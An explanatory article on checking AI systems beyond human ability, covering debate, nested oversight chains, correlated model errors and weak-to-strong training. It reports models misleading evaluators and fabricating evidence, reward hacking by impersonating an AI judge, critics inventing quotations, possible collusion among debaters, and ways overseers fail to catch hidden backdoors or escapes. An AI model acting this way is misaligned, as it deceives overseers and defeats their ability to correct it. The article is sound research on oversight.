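The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not put in less effort. But the model's wrong programs were more tangled, which made reading them less helpful, and these programs often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. In the passage task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

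These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how often models mislead people. The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators would surely have caught more errors if they had had an afternoon for each program. The programming reward was also crude, since the model only had to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. But the same mechanism can operate in a model of any size, as long as people's mistakes can influence the reward.

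More recent studies also find that evaluators miss a lot. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people judging answers from language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a wrong answer can have.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 assessments were wrong, the experts would miss 56 of the 100 errors and raise 134 objections, of which only 44 would be justified. Review would still help, because about 6.5 per cent of the assessments they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent before review.

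These experts could have assessed the videos themselves, and they had their own ratings to compare with the AI judge's. They revised only 21 per cent of their ratings after seeing a planted error, close to the 17 per cent they revised after seeing a correct assessment. Having an independent opinion probably protected them from the planted errors, and someone who could not have done the work would not have one.

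### Does mathematics rule out checking AI systems?

Besides checking an AI system's work, people could try to check the system itself before it does anything. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no procedure can determine whether a superintelligent system will harm people. A journal published a version of the argument in 2021.

The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a program that uses the procedure to predict whether the program itself will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

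Now suppose that a procedure could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program T with an input I, and build a new program that does the following:

1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If T stops, it does something harmful.

Any program T can be put inside a new program that harms people exactly when T stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result: if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

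The theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies all programs as harmful or harmless. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. A checker may also answer "don't know", and a developer can refuse to run anything it does not clear. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs but would never have to approve a harmful one, and no theorem rules out building it.

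Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, which are very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them all, but people can settle some sizes. In 2016, about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled that size in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without proof that the apps are safe, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

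In practice, size is a bigger obstacle. A real computer has limited memory, so a checker could in principle go through every possible state. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking every state of a large AI model is therefore infeasible, though not strictly impossible.

Developers could build only systems that they can verify, as engineers already do for some safety-critical software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that this would be too restrictive for a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. Their objection concerns usefulness, so developers could still choose to build a less useful system that they can verify.

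Nobody can currently prove how a large language model will behave across everything people might ask of it, so a developer who insisted on such a proof would have to give up the most capable systems available. The developer would also need a formal definition of harm. The impossibility proof assumes such a definition, but nobody has one.

An easier option is to leave the model unverified and restrict what work people accept from it. A company could let the model search freely for programs or mathematical results, and use only those that come with a computer-checked proof. The company would keep much of the model's ability, but somebody would have to write and check a precise specification for every task. It would also have to turn down work like the chemical plant review, where the list of failures is valuable because nobody knows in advance what should be on it.

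## Can AI assistants extend human judgement?

In the chemical plant example, a second AI system could look for failures that the first one missed. People would then need to settle only the points where the two disagree.

Debate is the best-known version of this idea. Two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who may be a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Each system is rewarded for beating the other. The method depends on their claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, false answers will tend to lose and training will favour true ones. Developers can then use the trained system's answers without holding a debate each time.

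### One disputed receipt

Suppose a company wants to know how much its staff spent on travel last year, and the answer is spread over 1,024 receipts. One AI system, the proposer, answers £310,000. Another, the critic, objects that this is wrong. The judge is an accountant who has no time to add up all the receipts, so the debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer splits its claim in two. It puts the first 512 receipts at £150,000 and the other 512 at £160,000.
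2. The judge checks that the two figures add up to £310,000.
3. The critic picks the half that it considers wrong.
4. The proposer splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one receipt is left.
5. The judge reads that receipt and compares it with the proposer's figure.

If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, so a critic that knows every amount can trace the error to a single receipt. If the total is right and the proposer reports each part correctly, there is no error for the critic to find. Either way, the accountant checks ten additions and reads one receipt. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers, which takes 20 rounds for a range of about a million numbers.

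They also give an everyday example, in which two systems advise someone where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might feel sure of the answer after each statement and change her mind after the next, so the debate has to continue until one side has nothing useful to add. It can still be short, because it follows a single line of argument and ignores everything that neither side needs to dispute, such as the quality of Bali's beaches.

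### What the theorems promise

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If H is the judge's verdict on a question q, the proposer can win a debate with one statement on each side when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

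The formula means that there is a statement x for which the judge sides with the proposer, whatever reply y the critic gives. Longer debates add more statements and replies to the formula.

Irving and colleagues show that a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE by judging a debate with optimal play and a polynomial number of rounds. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many problems that a polynomial-time judge could not solve alone, though nobody has proved it.

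In theory, then, a judge could supervise systems far more capable than itself. But the assumptions are strong. Both debaters must have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and always try to win. The judge must apply a fixed rule to the final exchange and never make a mistake, whereas people get tired and respond to flattery. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with real people and AI systems.

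A more recent theorem concerns how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a proposer that writes out every step of a computation and a critic that points to one faulty step. If the computation consists of s elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits of the debate. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. Twenty of them tell the judge which step the critic disputes, and the other three give that step's inputs and result.

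If real debates worked like this, they would solve much of the problem of volume, since the judge would need to read only one more bit each time the work doubled in length. But the theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, and bits are a poor measure of human effort, since a person may need an afternoon to understand one disputed step in a research project.

### Errors that neither side can find

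The critic in the receipts example could look up every amount, but real critics often cannot find an error so easily. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

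Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be correct, and one is wrong. The critic can detect that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it has learned from many similar cases, but can't identify the wrong step. If it picks a step at random, the judge has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the error. Splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because the critic can't tell which half contains the error.

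Now suppose another argument has 100 correct steps, and a dishonest critic insists that one of them is wrong. The judge sees almost the same debate. If she considers the two situations equally likely at the start, and then checks k random steps without finding an error, the probability that the argument is sound is

100 / (200 − k).

After one check this is 50.3 per cent, after ten it is 52.6 per cent, and after 50 it is 66.7 per cent. She has to check 89 steps, nearly the whole argument, to reach 90 per cent.

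Some long arguments are easier to judge. If an argument's conclusion would fail only when at least 30 of its 100 steps were wrong, checking ten steps at random would expose a false conclusion about 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on debate when an argument is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument.

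A dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw in its argument is, either. Barnes and Christiano describe a debater that picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It uses the sub-claim to support its answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater has probably asserted several falsehoods, but it can't tell which of its sub-claims are false.

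### Two replies to the problem

The 2018 theorem assumed the honest side had unlimited computing power, so it did not account for how hard it can be to find errors. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that for some questions the honest side can win with a polynomial-time strategy, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more computing power.

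This requires an argument for the correct answer that the honest system can produce and people can check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a demanding condition because an argument may be short when another AI system judges it, but too long to write down when every step has to be simple enough for a person. Similarly, an experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance but need a textbook to justify every part of the judgement to a layperson.

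In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to avoid this. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the procedure. A system called the prover splits a claim into sub-claims. A second system, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to say where the error is. The prover then chooses the sub-claim on which it expects the estimator to be most mistaken, and the debate continues there.

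In the 100-step example, the estimator could give every step a 99 per cent chance of being correct. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the error is has no obvious way to benefit from this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect to gain and a dishonest one to lose, provided that the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, about 80 per cent of the sub-claims it rates at 80 per cent must be true.

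The claim must also break down into sub-claims that the judge can settle, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Long chains tend to be unstable. If each of 100 independent steps has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the whole chain has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. At 99.9 per cent per step, it has a 90 per cent chance. The estimator would need to tell these two cases apart, so the theorem is least useful for arguments in which a single hidden error is fatal.

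Guan and Hou tried to train systems this way on reading-comprehension questions. The systems did not learn to argue truthfully, and instead settled on uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theorem and the strategies that training finds. However, they started from a model with about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the failure is weak evidence about what stronger models could learn.

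### Missing information or missing ability

Debate can help a judge who lacks information by drawing attention to the right evidence. Helping a judge who has all the evidence but cannot evaluate it is harder, and early experiments mostly tested the easier case.

In the 2018 experiment, for instance, two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

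Later studies used long stories. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Khan and colleagues found clear gains in 2024 when only the debaters could read the story. The gains are smaller when judges can read it too. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding without hiding evidence from them, and found little or no gain.

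In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate instead of only prompting them. Judges' accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on questions about stories they could not read.

Many of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. This can be a weak comparison. Julian Michael notes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier study accepted the consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time. Debate still performed better when he and his colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge.

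Even gains that come only from better information would help oversight. A critic that found the one suspicious passage in millions of words of agent logs would save investigators a lot of time. Such a critic would be less help to a mathematician who has read a whole proof and cannot follow it.

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested how well a weaker model could judge a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the stronger model criticised each solution. The weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the criticism, then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored its judgements on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

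| Strong model / judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

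In the three successful pairs, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once they had a critic's opinion to rely on.

This is good evidence that debate can make up for a lack of ability on some tasks, but five pairs are too few to establish exactly when. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition under which debate helps as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

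### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants who were not experts in the subjects under debate. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange about them, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

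About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The improvement is statistically significant, but participants would have scored 50 per cent by guessing. The percentages suggest that about 92 people were in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the 9-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. The participants lacked both information and expertise, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the debates supplied.

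Combining judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a confidence-weighted vote within small groups, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting participants discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. Participants' confidence was somewhat informative, but those who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time.

AI judges had mixed results. When not prompted towards a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though its fall was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The performance of AI judges matters because large-scale training requires far more verdicts than people could give.

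### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge its solutions. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how a task is scored, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

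Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and earned more in that role when fewer of the judge's votes went to the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

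(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45,

or 45 per cent, of the gap. The absolute gain is small. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't simply stop training at the best moment.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues limited each objection to 150 words, which kept training stable but may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which did not train the debaters, replies had made no measurable difference.

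One result counts against the idea that the truth is easier to defend. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic by giving it the correct verdicts and rewarding it for persuading the judge of them. The critic improved only slowly, though the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its task. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence for the idea, but it used subjective questions, so it could not test whether the more persuasive answers were true.

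In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people's role in this kind of training to be designing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the rules. They consider it impractical for people to judge attempts that may run to millions of tokens. Human judgement then reaches the trained model only through an AI judge, which also needs oversight. One option is nested oversight, a chain in which each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one.

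### AI critiques and false alarms

A full debate may be unnecessary for everyday review. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate with less computation. They also cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

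False alarms take up human time. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are faulty. An AI critic objects to 40 of the faulty changes and to 95 of the 950 sound ones. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to examine each objection, she spends 45 hours on them, including almost 32 on false alarms. This is far less than the 500 hours she would need to spend half an hour on every change, but ten faulty changes get through without an objection.

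The ratio of real faults to false alarms is worse when faults are rare. If only ten changes were faulty, she would have to examine 107 of the same critic's objections to find eight real faults. After a dozen false alarms in a row, she may start dismissing objections without reading them properly.

The time a reviewer needs to check an objection also depends on its form. If the critic supplies an input that makes a program crash, the reviewer can run it and check within a minute, but a warning that the design "may be fragile" could take all day to assess. Developers can save reviewers time by requiring critics to provide a test or a quotation wherever possible, but they would lose valid objections that don't fit that form.

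Code review records show that companies already use AI reviewers. But as of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using debate or similar methods in production. Brown-Cohen and Kenton present their work as research and don't claim that Google DeepMind trains its released models this way. AI companies publish little about their training methods, so one may be using debate without having said so.

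### When debate fails

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic before relying on it, to see whether it recognises errors better than the judge does and whether the judge will verify its objections. If either answer is no, debate is unlikely to help. A company can run both tests on old tasks with known answers. But tasks that people have already settled often have arguments short enough to check, so good results on them don't rule out obfuscated arguments on harder ones.

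Debate also fails if the systems stop competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge, so they want to start debate training before systems become misaligned. In a mild test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training for reward overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. This is encouraging, but a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a written instruction, and Kenton and colleagues leave that case to later work.

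Debate also cannot supply evidence that does not exist yet, such as evidence of how a training method will work on much more capable models. A judge may understand what the two systems disagree about and still have no way to settle it. Kenton and colleagues expect similar trouble with fuzzy tasks, where success criteria are unclear and human judgement is itself unreliable. On these tasks, a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

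## Can a chain of AI overseers reach systems far above human ability?

With nested oversight, people would directly oversee only the first AI system in a chain, and each system would oversee the next. Each system would be only slightly more capable than its overseer, but a single undetected failure could put an untrustworthy system in charge of all the later ones.

In 2025, Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to quantify this trade-off by estimating how likely such a chain is to succeed and how many steps it should have.

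### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between two AI models, an overseer and an opponent that works against it. Each has an Elo score, a rating of player strength that gives the chance of winning a match, as in chess. If the overseer's score is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal scores each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24 per cent of its games, and one 400 points behind wins 9 per cent.

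A more capable model is not necessarily a much better overseer, so the researchers scored about 15 language models separately on general ability and on performance in oversight games. The general scores came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The game scores came from matches between the models, with separate scores for playing the overseer and the opponent.

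They expected general ability to affect skill at a game in three phases. At first, a model is too weak to play, and a small gain in general ability doesn't improve its play. Once it can play, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points of skill, called the slope. Eventually, the model plays as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one has greater general ability. All three phases appeared in a simple test game in which players take turns to count up by one to four numbers and whoever says "21" wins.

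### Why extra steps help at first

Suppose developers want to oversee a system that is 500 points above their trusted overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead of it at the relevant game. If both sides gain one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability (a slope of 1), the overseer would be 200 points ahead of a system of equal general ability.

If it oversees the target directly, it is 300 points behind and succeeds about 15 per cent of the time. The developers could instead add a system halfway between the two, 250 points above the overseer in general ability. The overseer's head start cancels 200 of those points, so it is only 50 points behind in the game and succeeds about 43 per cent of the time. The halfway system then oversees the target, also with a 43 per cent chance. Both steps must succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

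0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 0.18.

For a chain of n equal steps, with a total gap of g in general ability and d in skill at the game, the chance of success is

p(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))ⁿ.

| Steps | Overseer's position in the game at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
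| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 61% | 14% |

Shorter steps are easier, but even against a system no more capable than itself, the overseer's 200-point head start gives it only a 76 per cent chance of success. Each additional step is also another chance to fail, so a chain of ten steps would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

The best number of steps therefore depends on the head start. With no head start, one step is best, although it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. With a head start of 600 points, one step succeeds 64 per cent of the time and three steps succeed 79 per cent. This also explains why, for a fixed gap in skill at the game, a larger gap in general ability makes nested oversight easier, a result that Engels and colleagues call counterintuitive. If a system is much more capable than its overseer but only slightly better at the game, the overseer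 must have a larger head start.

Even 79 per cent is far below what people expect of other dangerous technologies. As the same researchers point out, the United States requires nuclear reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. For a three-step chain to work 99 per cent of the time, each step needs a success rate of about 99.7 per cent, so each overseer must be about 990 points ahead of the system it oversees. If developers had to repeat that chain for every new system, they would have about an even chance of at least one failure in 69 repetitions.

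### Results from four games

The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | Overseer | 13.5% |
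| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains a deliberately hidden fault | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI system from escaping, in a story narrated by another model | Overseer | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite debate as the most successful of the four games, but its success rate is not directly comparable with the others. A judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's rate is therefore less impressive than it looks.

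Oversight works best when overseers start with an advantage over the systems they oversee and improve faster than those systems as both become more capable. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Mafia and Wargames, both sides improved, but overseers improved faster. In these three games, the best number of oversight steps rises with the capability gap between the first overseer and the final system, because the more capable overseers later in the chain have a larger advantage.

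Backdoor Code shows the opposite pattern. Overseers began with an advantage, but their opponents gained more from each point of general ability. Two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and after that adding a step no longer helps. If these trends continued, sufficiently capable models would be better at hiding faults than equally capable models at finding them.

Engels and colleagues suggest designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer. A developer can do this by giving the overseer more information or requiring the other system to explain its work. But the task must still test for the failure that matters. For example, a system that loses every debate about reading comprehension could still be able to hide a fault in a program.

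### How far to trust the estimates

The models in these experiments had general scores between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points. The success rates for a 400-point gap therefore assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. In their post about the work, the researchers write that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of around 1,000 points, which is an even longer extrapolation. If skill levels off for one side before the other, the real rates could be much higher or lower.

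The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and the slopes could be different for the newer systems that have long since overtaken it. A chat leaderboard is also an imperfect measure of general ability, because people may vote for a more pleasant answer over a more accurate one. Finally, the researchers instructed the opposing models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

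No person played the overseer in these games, so the results provide little evidence about the first step of a real chain, in which people must decide whether to trust a system somewhat more capable than themselves. That step has all the problems of checking work beyond one's own ability, and every later step depends on it.

Winning a game also doesn't make a system trustworthy. An overseer that finds a hidden fault has learned that the system is unsafe, but the chain can continue only if developers fix or replace the system. But developers can try again after a failure they notice. The formula treats every failed step as the end of the chain, so it may make nested oversight look less promising than it is.

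The formula also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. In the two-step example, each step had a 43 per cent chance of success. If both steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 43 per cent of the time instead of 18 per cent. Correlation between steps can therefore help a chain. It is more worrying if an overseer has the same blind spots as the system it oversees, because each step is then less likely to succeed.

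### Overseers that make the same mistakes

A developer might try to make each step more reliable by using several overseers at once. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8 per cent of faults. But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that none of the three can detect, all three miss about 10 per cent, and adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly changes that.

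Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, since two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what one would expect from two independent models with the same accuracy. If chance agreement is 68 per cent and observed agreement is 84 per cent, the similarity is 0.5. Independent models score 0. The measure takes account of how confident the models are and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

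Nine models then judged the answers of 39 others on more than 8,000 exam-style questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 per cent against 41 per cent.

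A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This is a particular problem when all the models in a chain come from one company, since they may share training data and methods. Using a different company's model might help, but perhaps less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

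These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, but later studies support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. No public information links the two models, though such a close match makes an undisclosed connection plausible.

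Forecasting gives a more direct sense of how little a second opinion can add. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If three forecasters have equally variable errors with a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves

(1 + 2r) / 3

of the original variance. At 0.77, averaging removes only 15 per cent of it. At 0.2, a typical figure for human forecasters, it removes 53 per cent. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

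The remaining disagreements can still be valuable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, partly because the vote also counted weaker models. But on 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. An overseer who could recognise when a dissenting model was right would do much better than one who counted votes.

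### Can a student outperform its teacher?

Overseers can also help train the next system in the chain by labelling its answers as right or wrong. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels might learn the weaker model's mistakes. If it did, each system in the chain would be no better than the one before it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors and trained much larger models from the GPT-4 family on the small models' labels. The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. This is probably because a strong model already knows a lot about a task such as judging whether a sentence is positive, so imperfect labels can be enough to show it which task to perform. It may also find the supervisor's mistakes harder to learn than the task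 itself.

To measure the effect, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for its performance. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, or 75 per cent of the gap. A student that does no better than its teacher recovers none of it.

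On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *weak to strong generalization*, the resulting model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

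Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, though they could recover more than 40 per cent when the teacher was closer to them in size. They usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is discouraging because companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave as people want.

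The researchers also tested a chain in which a small model trained a somewhat larger one, which trained a larger one still, and that model trained the final student. The chain clearly improved results on chess, where students had learned poorly from much smaller teachers. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Intermediate steps seem to help mainly when the student fails to learn because it is so much larger than its teacher.

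When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned more of the teacher's errors. As in debate training, developers without correct answers could not tell when to stop training.

The results may also overstate how well human supervision would work. These models had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors.

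### What later experiments add

Goel and colleagues repeated this kind of training with smaller open models and found that students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers. On average, the students began at 75.1 per cent accuracy and their teachers, which had already been trained on the tasks, scored 79.2. After learning from the teachers' labels, the students reached 82.5 per cent, compared with 86.3 when trained on correct labels. They had therefore recovered

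(82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2) ≈ 0.46,

or 46 per cent, of the gap. A teacher with different strengths can supply knowledge that the student lacks. If models' errors become more alike as they improve, there will be less of this knowledge to pass on.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tried to remove the teacher's wrong labels before training a student on the rest. They built a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity and estimates whether each label is correct, then kept only the labels it rated highest. On general-knowledge questions, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones in five of eight comparisons, better in one and worse in two. They also report that gains accumulated when each trained student became the next teacher.

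Their measure of success starts from the untrained student instead of the teacher, which makes a large difference. In one comparison, the teacher scored 43.1 per cent, the untrained student 73.8 and a student trained on correct labels 81.2. By Burns and colleagues' measure, which starts from the teacher, the untrained student had already closed 81 per cent of the gap to the student trained on correct labels. Training on unfiltered labels raised its score to only 74.7, while training on filtered labels raised it to 80.9. By the stricter measure, filtering increased the share of the gap closed from 12 to 96 per cent.

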